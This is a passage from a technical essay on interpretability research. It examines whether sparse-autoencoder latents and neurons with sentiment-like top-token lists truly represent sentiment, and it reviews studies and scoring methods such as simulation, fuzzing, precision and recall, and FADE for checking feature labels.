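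Keeman argues that a representation that distinguishes the pairs can't be relying on emotion words. This holds for words like "furious", but the representation could still rely on other positive or negative words. VADER, a tool that scores text largely by looking up words in a sentiment lexicon, gave significantly different scores to the emotional and neutral stories, partly because of words such as "death", "died" and "wrong", which would be a problem for a study of sentiment. But VADER's scores were often in the wrong direction, with a slightly positive median for rage and grief and a negative one for admiration. Word polarity therefore can't explain success at telling positive emotions from negative ones in these stories.

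### A latent for "knack" and "reputation"

Several readings remain possible for a real feature, latent 2961 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia gives it two labels, "adjectives expressing strong opinions or characteristics" and "descriptive adjectives indicating positive or negative evaluations". The tokens it promotes most are "reputation", "knack", "tendency" and "penchant", followed by words like "grasp", "repertoire" and "habit". None of these is an adjective, and most have no clear polarity of their own.

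The labels and the promoted tokens are consistent if the latent is active at an adjective just before one of these nouns, as in "an uncanny knack" or "a terrible reputation". The tokens it suppresses support this idea. All ten of the most promoted tokens are singular nouns, while at least seven of the ten most suppressed are plurals, including "steps", "events" and "attacks". After "a terrible", a singular noun is likely and a plural would be ungrammatical. The same idea would also explain why the labels include both polarities, since a reputation can be excellent or terrible.

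On this account, the latent could represent an evaluative adjective before a noun, help to predict a particular group of nouns, or represent intensity and promote these nouns as a side effect. Neuronpedia currently lists no known activations for the latent, so we can't compare its labels with the tokens or passages that activate it. The latent is active on 0.163% of tokens, or about one in 600, which is compatible with all three readings, so the available information doesn't settle which is right.

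Comparing the latent's activations on a few pairs of texts could narrow this down. If the latent helps predict the nouns that follow, it should be more active at "uncanny" in "She has an uncanny" than in "Her timing was uncanny", and it may also be active at "a" in "She has a". If it responds to strong evaluations in general, "Her timing was uncanny" should be enough to activate it.

### Are such lists obvious or misleading?

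Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they can infer from a list alone. In an online discussion of early results with SAEs, one participant didn't find the top tokens of each direction very enlightening in isolation. Another suggested that it was pretty obvious what two of the latents were doing. The list for one was "vs", "differently", "compared", "greater", "all" and "per", and the list for the other was "I", "My" and "personally".

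Someone replied that it did seem obvious, but that this could easily be misleading. The first latent might detect those exact tokens whatever the context, or it might detect comparison in general. It might also do something more complicated, such as help complete discussions of shopping lists, where comparison words happen to be useful. A list of sentiment words leaves the same possibilities open. One participant suggested starting from the property instead of the latent. People would rate how calm or upset a text is around each token, and researchers would then look for features whose activations correlate with these ratings.

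Coherent lists carry some information. A latent with "I", "My" and "personally" at the top probably has something to do with the first person. The disagreement is about whether that rough topic is enough to infer the latent's function. Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 SAEs behind several of the examples above, warns in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that pages built from the highest activations can be "very misleading". Bloom recommends looking for cases where they mislead and suggests statistical selection effects as one place to start.

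Selecting only the highest activations can hide what causes them. Suppose a latent's activation is 5 if the current word is a strong adjective, plus 5 if a noun is likely to come next. The highest activations, at 10, all have both properties. A reader who sees only these cases can't tell whether the adjective, the likely noun or the combination matters. Passages with just one property, which have an activation of 5, would show that each contributes separately, but they never reach the top of the list.

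### Why an SAE might prefer words to content

Ma and colleagues addressed this problem in tests of a large number of latents, though they studied reasoning features rather than sentiment features. These latents are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text, and other researchers might take them to represent reasoning. The same ambiguity arises because words like "wait" and "therefore" are common in such solutions, just as "superb" is common in praise.

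They begin with a mathematical argument that SAEs tend to pick up the words. Suppose an activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between different pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 further directions, all at right angles to each other and to v₁, with an average squared length of 1. Suppose also that the SAE already has exactly these k directions, so it could reconstruct h perfectly if there were no penalty on activity. It chooses the numbers z₁, …, z_k that minimise

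‖h − (z₁v₁ + … + z_kv_k)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each zᵢ separately. Let xᵢ be the projection of h onto direction i. For positive z, the derivative of (xᵢ − z)² + λz is 2(z − xᵢ) + λ, which is zero at z = xᵢ − λ/2. The SAE therefore moves each projection towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if its size is less than λ/2.

The cue has its whole strength in one direction, so it loses only λ/2 and ends up at a − λ/2. The varied part has many small projections, each with a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), and most of them may fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

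b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The number u is the threshold measured in standard deviations of one projection. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 and the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. If the varied part covers 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% of its squared length survives (the exact value is 1.2%). With 400 directions, less than 0.01% survives. If the same variation lay along a single direction, about 72% would survive. The loss therefore occurs because the variation is spread over many directions, not because the content is weak or unimportant.

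Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest latents. These SAEs can retain at most a fraction (K/(k − 1)) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the varied part. This bound tends to zero as k grows with K fixed.

The argument assumes an ideal set of directions and ignores how SAEs are trained, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. Its main assumption is that the content has no stable direction of its own. This seems plausible for reasoning, which can take very different forms, but less so for polarity. If favourable texts share one component however they are worded, as work on a single sentiment direction suggests, an SAE can keep that component as easily as a cue. The theorem therefore gives less reason to doubt a polarity latent than a reasoning latent.

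### Inserting a few tokens

For the experiments, Ma and colleagues used two sets of reasoning texts, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, and compared them with ordinary web text. They drew 1,000 texts from each source and recorded the highest activation of every latent in each text. They then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

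d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The candidates for each combination of model, layer and reasoning corpus were the 100 latents with the highest d. Their average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so they separated the two kinds of text reasonably well.

The next step was to insert a candidate's top-activating tokens into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. Ma and colleagues placed three tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the text or put them in place of random words. They also tried pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens with the words that usually precede them. For each latent, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the method with the largest effect:

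| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05 |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. These four configurations show how much the results varied. The last is from an additional experiment. Each row adds up to 100 latents.

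| Model, layer and reasoning corpus | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The range of 45% to 90% includes small effects as well as large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, 43% of the latents were token-driven to some degree, but only one showed a large effect. When Ma and colleagues selected the candidates from Gemma 3 4B by two other measures, the total was 95% or 96%, so the selection method doesn't explain the result.

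Keeping the best of several methods could produce false positives, but there should be very few, even with eight attempts per latent. With 500 texts in each group, chance alone would give a d of at least 0.2 less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The size of the increase depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation over the candidate latents was 416.5 on ordinary web text, 549.8 after a few tokens were inserted and 558.3 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap. The corresponding medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by that measure it closed only about 36%. Latents with very high activations dominate the mean, and a more typical latent probably responds to more than the inserted tokens.

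### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A latent can pass the insertion test and still respond to a style of writing. To refute the claim that a context-dependent candidate detects reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro wrote two kinds of text. One kind contained the pattern Gemini had proposed for the latent, but no reasoning. The other kept the reasoning of a text that strongly activated the latent but changed the wording.

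A counterexample counted as successful if its activation was more than half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped after finding three successful texts of each kind. Gemini then used all the results to classify the latent.

Gemini concluded that one latent in Gemma 3 4B responds to "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". The latent was strongly active on a text that begins "First, I need to identify my suitcase on the crowded luggage carousel". Another latent was active when a solution to a problem about sharing bananas contained "I should divide", but not when the solution gave the same calculation without the first person.

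Ma and colleagues analysed up to 20 context-dependent latents in each main configuration, 248 in total, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features. One appendix gives the total as 153, without explanation. The additional models and selection methods produced none either.

This result is strong evidence that the label "reasoning" was too broad for these latents, but the standard was very strict. A latent could respond correctly to most texts and still fail, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. The experiment shows that exceptions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Some counterexamples are also debatable. In one, the narrator works out which board is the bottom piece of a bookshelf, which many people would consider simple reasoning. Because Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts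 and classified the latents, its mistakes at one stage could also carry over to the next.

Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the latents they tested, which they had selected for a difference in activation, and to whether each latent represents reasoning by itself. A latent could still mix a cue with some of the content, or the model could represent reasoning across many latents or in a way that isn't a sum of directions.

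### Applying the tests to sentiment

To test sentiment latents in the same way, one could select latents that separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, insert their top tokens into neutral text, and then write praise that avoids those tokens. However, inserting "superb" may well make a text more favourable, whereas inserting "wait" into a news report doesn't turn it into reasoning. A real polarity feature should therefore become more active when "superb" is inserted, and a researcher who used the insertion test unchanged would wrongly class it as a word detector.

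The inserted words therefore must not change the opinion, as in "The word 'superb' has six letters" or a sentence that mentions a film called *Superb*. Paraphrases are easier to transfer. A review can express the same judgement by mentioning a refund or a second visit to the cinema, and human readers can check that the opinion has stayed the same.

Because a latent can mix cue and content, it helps to vary the two independently instead of looking for a single counterexample. Suppose a latent has these average activations, which are invented:

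| | Favourable opinion | No opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed word | 9 | 5 |
| Contains no listed word | 2 | 0 |

The listed words raise the activation by 7 in favourable texts and by 5 in the others, an average of 6. A favourable opinion raises it by 4 when a listed word is present and by 2 when none is, an average of 3. Such a latent responds to both, but about twice as strongly to the words. Calling it a word detector would be nearly as inaccurate as calling it a polarity feature. Someone using it to find favourable reviews would get only a weak response to those that don't use the listed words.

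A latent that fails these tests also doesn't show that the model as a whole relies on words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, trained probes on whole activation vectors from six Llama and Gemma models, using 96 emotional stories without emotion words and 96 neutral counterparts. In every model, the probes scored every emotional story higher than every neutral one (an AUROC of 1.000). Vivid but neutral descriptions scored only 0.04 on average, against 0.999 for the emotional stories, so the probes weren't just detecting detailed writing. Scores for identifying which of eight emotions a story suggested were 1% to 7% lower than for texts that contained emotion words. Keeman's probes could combine information from every direction in the vector, while Ma and colleagues tested one latent at a time. A model could represent the opinion in "asked for her money back" even if each latent with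 "dreadful" at the top of its list responds mainly to the word.

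## Testing a label on new text and at weaker activations

Besides writing test sentences, researchers can test a label by running the model on a different corpus, looking at positions where the feature is only weakly active, or measuring how well someone could predict the feature's activations from the label. They need these checks because the strongest examples are an unrepresentative sample of what a feature responds to.

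Suppose a latent is active at about 2,200 positions in a corpus, like the GPT-2 latent in layer 8. In this invented example, 200 of those positions are words of praise, with activations between 6 and 10. The other 2,000 are a mixture, such as "very", "gold" and the first word of "Great Britain", with activations below 3. The label "positive sentiment" then fits all 20 of the highest activations, but only 9% of the positions where the latent is active. A random sample of 20 of these positions would contain about two words of praise.

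### One neuron in four corpora

A list can also change completely with the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older transformer that reads text in both directions, so the vector at any position can reflect the whole sentence. It places a marker before each sentence, and researchers often use the final vector at that marker to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of this vector's 768 entries as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from the question-and-answer website Quora, a set of Wikipedia passages for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ranked the sentences in each corpus separately.

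In the Quora corpus, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering corpus, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would probably label the neuron "questions about songs".

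Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that most activated a neuron or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, so the top sentences did have something in common. The top sentences for random directions showed patterns about as often as those for neurons. But the patterns differed between corpora, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

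One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy.

Another explanation is that BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. If the sentences furthest along a direction happen to have similar vectors, they will share a topic even when the direction is unrelated to that topic. In support of this, the top sentences for a neuron were more similar to each other's near neighbours when annotators had found a pattern.

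The last explanation is that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators averaged anywhere from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per set.

Unusual sentences also produce many of the top activations. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a rap lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. The patterns still changed between corpora after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, so outliers don't fully explain the changes.

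A feature can have a single meaning even when its top tokens differ between kinds of text. For example, a feature for intensity could activate most strongly on "superb" and "brilliant" in film reviews, and on "devastating" and "catastrophic" in news about earthquakes. Someone who saw only one of these lists would label the feature as positive or negative, but seeing both might lead them to the correct label, "strong language".

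Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some patterns that held in all four corpora. They sorted the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In a single corpus, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but if the corpora were unrelated, chance would produce only about one such pair in 13 million. BERT therefore has some directions that are consistently related to particular words, though the top ten sentences from one corpus are a poor way to find them.

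This study covers only whole-sentence vectors from the last layer of one model, and SAE latents may behave better. But whether a latent activates still depends on the corpus. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a Gemma 2 model on 10 million tokens of web text and found that, on average, 15% of the latents in its larger SAEs were never active, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAEs' training data.

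### Sampling the whole range of activation

A researcher who stays with one corpus can still examine examples below the top-activating ones. The two common ways to sample them can give very different impressions of the same latent. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled from each. Paulo and colleagues used deciles, each containing a tenth of the positions where the latent is active.

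The invented latent above has a maximum activation of 10. Splitting its activations into intervals of width 1 would put praise in the top four and the mixture in the bottom three, leaving the three between them empty. Splitting them into deciles would put 220 positions in each. The top decile would include all 200 words of praise, and the other nine would contain only the mixture. The label would therefore seem to fit four of the seven occupied intervals but only one of the ten deciles.

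A member of Bricken and colleagues' team scored 412 activation intervals without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. The score reflected how specific the explanation was and how well the examples fitted it. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Intervals with higher activations fitted the explanations better. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that seem to have a single meaning at their highest activations turn out to have several at lower ones.

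"Towards Monosemanticity" reports a more exact measurement for a latent that responds to Arabic script, since a program can check which script a token belongs to. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the corpus were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5, and 25% where the latent was barely active. A label based on the top examples would therefore be wrong for three quarters of the weakest activations. Arabic was still almost 200 times as common among those activations as in the whole corpus, so even a weak activation was evidence of Arabic script.

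No program can look up whether a passage is favourable, so a similar test for sentiment needs a judge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, as a judge for four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. Opus rated how well each label fitted about 1,000 activations. The ratings were consistently high for strong activations and fell as the activations became weaker. The researchers had chosen these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the label for a typical latent may fit less well.

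The fall has several possible causes. A weak activation might represent low confidence that the concept is present, or a loosely related idea, as when the bridge latent was weakly active for other landmarks in San Francisco. Interference from other features, a flaw in the SAE, or a slightly wrong label could also cause the fall. A sentiment latent that is strongly active at "superb" and weakly active at "decent" may be tracking how positive a word is, and the weak activations would then support the label. Weak activations at "Great Britain" would count against the label, because "Great" is part of a name there and not praise.

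### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues aren't too concerned about poor ratings at the weak end, because they expect the largest activations to have the most effect on the model's behaviour. If the rest of the model were linear, a latent with activation a and direction d would change the logit of a token whose output direction is u by

a (d · u)

If a latent's effect were proportional to its activation, an activation of 8 would have eight times the effect of an activation of 1. This holds in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, apart from a rescaling step. They say they have only informal arguments that it holds in deeper models. Templeton and colleagues add that setting small activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

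Other researchers reply that weak activations are numerous and that later layers can use them. In the invented example, activations total 1,600 on the 200 words of praise and 3,000 on the 2,000 other positions. Each weak activation has a small effect, but together they make up 65% of the total activation. A later feature might also add up a latent for landmarks and a latent for praise, and become active when both are weakly active. Someone who understood the two latents only at high activations couldn't explain this. These researchers accept that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but point out that it does some harm.

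The disagreement is partly about how activation is distributed, which researchers can measure by calculating what share of each latent's total activation falls on positions that fit the label. Most of the Arabic latent's activation fell on such positions. For the invented latent, the share is 35%, even though the label fits all of its top 20 activations.

Whether weaker activations matter also depends on the purpose of the label. Someone who wants to flag enthusiastic reviews can set a threshold of 5 and ignore activations below it. But an explanation of how the model computes its next prediction has to include those activations, because the model doesn't apply that threshold.

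### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers have also automated the comparison between labels and activations. The oldest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues used for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model reads the label and a passage and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

r = Σ (sⱼ − s̄)(aⱼ − ā) / √( Σ (sⱼ − s̄)² · Σ (aⱼ − ā)² )

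A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score of 0 means they are no better than chance.

The result depends heavily on which passages are used. Bills and colleagues used five with very high activations and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why this can miss serious errors. Suppose a neuron is active only at "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake about "2001" affects the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

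In the passage "a superb film", a simulator given either the label "the word 'superb'" or the label "positive sentiment" will predict high activation at "superb" and low activation elsewhere, so simulation on such passages can't show which label is better. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by taking half of their passages from across the range of activation.

Paulo and colleagues developed cheaper methods in which a language model predicts only whether a latent is active. In detection, the model uses the label to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model uses the label to predict whether the latent is active on those tokens. They estimate that, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $600 by detection and $700 by fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 by simulation.

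It helps to use detection and fuzzing together. Suppose a latent is active at "great" when the word expresses praise, but not in "Great Britain" or "a great many", and its label is "the word 'great'". In a passage that activates the latent, the judge can easily use this label to tell whether the right token is marked, so the fuzzing score will be high. The detection score will be lower, because the judge will also choose passages that mention Great Britain.

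Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels on about 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three scores are related to human judgement but are not a substitute for it.

They then used detection and fuzzing to compare ways of choosing the examples from which a language model writes a label. For more than 500 latents, they tested each label on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, ten from each activation decile. Labels based only on the top examples were more concise and made it easier to reject non-activating passages. But they were less accurate overall, and their accuracy fell more sharply in the lower deciles. Labels based on examples from the whole activation range lost less accuracy there, though some were too broad to be informative. Testing labels only on top passages would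 have hidden this difference.

### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues use a stricter test. They treat a label as the claim that a neuron is active on every string that matches the label and on no others. Such a claim can fail in two ways, which they measure separately:

precision = (matching strings that activate the neuron) / (all matching strings)

recall = (matching strings that activate the neuron) / (all strings that activate the neuron)

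F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label with low precision covers strings that don't activate the neuron, while one with low recall misses strings that do. Templeton and colleagues describe the same quantities under different names. Their "specificity" is how often the concept is present when a latent is active, which is recall as defined here. Their "sensitivity" is how often the latent is active when the concept is present, which is precision.

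Suppose a latent is active in 450 of the texts in a test set, and two researchers propose different labels for it. These numbers are also invented:

| Label | Matching texts | Matching texts that activate the latent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "strong praise" | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "strong opinions, good or bad" | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

"Strong praise" has high precision, since 90 of the 100 texts that contain it activate the latent. But its recall is only 20%, because 360 of the 450 texts that activate the latent contain no strong praise. Most of those 360 contain strong criticism or other strong opinions, so the latent mostly tracks how strong an opinion is, rather than whether it is positive. A researcher who tested the label only on praise would miss this.

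Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write words and phrases that matched each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the strings matched the label.

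The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. Randomly assigned labels had an F1 of 0.00, so the original labels were informative, but on average they missed half of the strings that activated their neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active at "Wednesday" but not at "Thursday" in the test sentences, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, F1 had almost no correlation with the simulation score (−0.1), though this is less surprising given that all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1.

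This test counted any activation above zero as active, so it weighted weak and strong activations equally. Someone who considers weak activations unimportant could reasonably expect better results with a higher threshold.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the results depend on what a label means, and labels are often vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the words "related to". If a label is "words related to positive sentiment", it's unclear whether "delightful" should count in "not at all delightful", or whether "birthday" should count at all. Each choice changes which strings match the label, which changes the precision and recall.

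### Does the neuron do what its label suggests?

A label can predict when a neuron is active even if the neuron has no effect on the relevant behaviour. Huang and colleagues therefore added a test based on activation patching. Suppose some neurons are labelled as representing years. The test runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replaces these neurons' activations with their activations on "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons do represent the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

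They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, and varied how many neurons in a layer they patched. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked far better than either, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the labels mostly failed to identify them.

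The result may be due as much to the neurons as to their labels, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. They also didn't test sentiment.

### Latents that stay silent

A label may have low precision because it is too broad, or because the latent fails to respond to texts that closely resemble the ones that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to separate these causes by leaving the label out. They showed a language model 15 short passages that activated a latent, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had the model write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

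Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 latents from a very wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded to shortened passages. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) responded to a fifth or fewer. They conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, though these were a small minority in this sample.

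The new passages could have been poor imitations, so human judges compared them with real examples without knowing where each came from. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples, so poor imitations explain few of the failures.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of such gaps is that a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate latent for algebra. A latent for praise could be inactive at "delicious" for the same reason, and a list headed by "superb" would not show this.

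However, high sensitivity doesn't confirm a sentiment label. If all the examples contain "superb" or "brilliant", the new passages probably will too, and a latent that detects only those words will activate on them.

### The four FADE measures

Since each score misses some kinds of error, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine four measures in *FADE*. *Clarity* tests whether a language model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature. It compares these texts with random ones:

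G = |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than the random text. If texts of praise do so in 75% of pairs, G is 0.5.

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to natural text. A language model rates whether each passage contains the concept, and p is the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept has the higher activation. *Purity* uses the same ratings to measure whether the highest activations belong only to passages with the concept. It is the share of passages above an activation threshold that contain the concept, averaged over many thresholds. *Faithfulness* is a steering test that measures how much more often the concept appears when researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors while the model writes. R₀ is the share of texts containing the concept when the feature is set to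 zero, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. The score is (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if this is negative.

Puri and colleagues included the absolute value in G so that a neuron could represent a concept with low activations as well as high ones. But if a direction always has lower values for praise than for random text, p is 0 and G is 1, so the label "positive sentiment" would get the maximum clarity score even though high activations mean the opposite. Purity would be low, which would reveal the mistake.

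The averages below are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Features | Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

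The Neuronpedia labels do worst on clarity of the three activation-based measures. Puri and colleagues found that many labels for latents are close to the right concept but not precise enough. For example, the label "belt" describes a latent that responds to "under someone's belt". Passages that strongly activate this latent contain the word "belt", but a model that writes new sentences from the label will mostly write about clothing. The label "positive sentiment" could fail in the same way for a latent that responds only to praise for films.

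Puri and colleagues also examined labels for neurons that other researchers had chosen from a Llama model for their high simulation scores. Many of these neurons had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A neuron can therefore have a good simulation score and still activate strongly on text unrelated to its label.

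### How stable are the scores?

All these scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature, such as which passages the researchers happen to draw. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter by scoring the same latents repeatedly and changing one thing at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

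ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

An ICC near 1 means that some latents consistently score higher than others. An ICC near 0 means that a latent's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
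|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing new passages from the same corpus almost completely changed the ranking of the latents. Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable score and fuzzing unreliable throughout, although new draws affected fuzzing the least. Fuzzing agreed well with human ratings, but its sensitivity to wording is a reason to treat that agreement with caution.

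The ICC can be low even when the errors in the scores are small. If most latents are about equally easy to describe, their scores vary little, and small errors will change their order. A different corpus can also legitimately change the score of a latent that responds to a specialised topic. But that can't explain the effect of new draws from one corpus, and it probably doesn't explain the difference between two general collections of web text. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on each collection overlapped less than chance would predict.

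Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual latents, so these methods are safer for describing a large group of latents than for choosing one. Someone who searches an SAE for the latent with the best "positive sentiment" score may get a different latent with new passages. Comparing the labels from the two runs wouldn't reveal this, because van der Ben and colleagues found that labels stayed similar even when their scores changed substantially. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several independent draws and reporting how much the scores and the top-ranked latents change.

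## Whether random features produce equally convincing word lists

A tidy list of strong words is good evidence for a sentiment feature only if other kinds of features rarely produce one. As a baseline, researchers can apply the same procedure to features that have learned nothing about sentiment and see how often the results look just as convincing.

Suppose that 20% of the latents a researcher examines track sentiment, and that 90% of those have tidy lists of strong sentiment words. If only 10% of the other latents have such lists, finding one raises the probability that a latent tracks sentiment from 20% to 69%. If 80% of the others have them, the probability rises only to 22%, and the researcher can't tell from the list alone which case applies.

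### How similar words end up on the same list

After training, words that occur in similar contexts have similar input vectors, or embeddings. "Superb" and "brilliant" are therefore close together even before the first layer. "Dreadful" may be close to them too, because it also fits in "a … performance". This is one way a list can include both praise and criticism.

To see how this can produce a tidy list, suppose that the embedding of every word of praise is

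e = 0.8c + 0.6r

Here c is a direction that all these words share, r is different for each word, and all the vectors have length 1. A latent with direction c then has an activation of 0.8 at every word of praise. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, its activation at an unrelated word would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, so the words of praise would fill the top of the list.

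A random layer needn't disturb this. Multiply every vector by a matrix W whose n × n entries are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the projection of one onto the other has the same expected value as before:

E[(Wu) · (Wv)] = u · v

Its standard deviation is √((1 + (u · v)²)/n), so a latent with direction Wc would have an activation of about 0.8, give or take 0.05, at each word of praise. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions and mix in information from other tokens, but they add their output to the residual stream, so much of the original embedding can remain.

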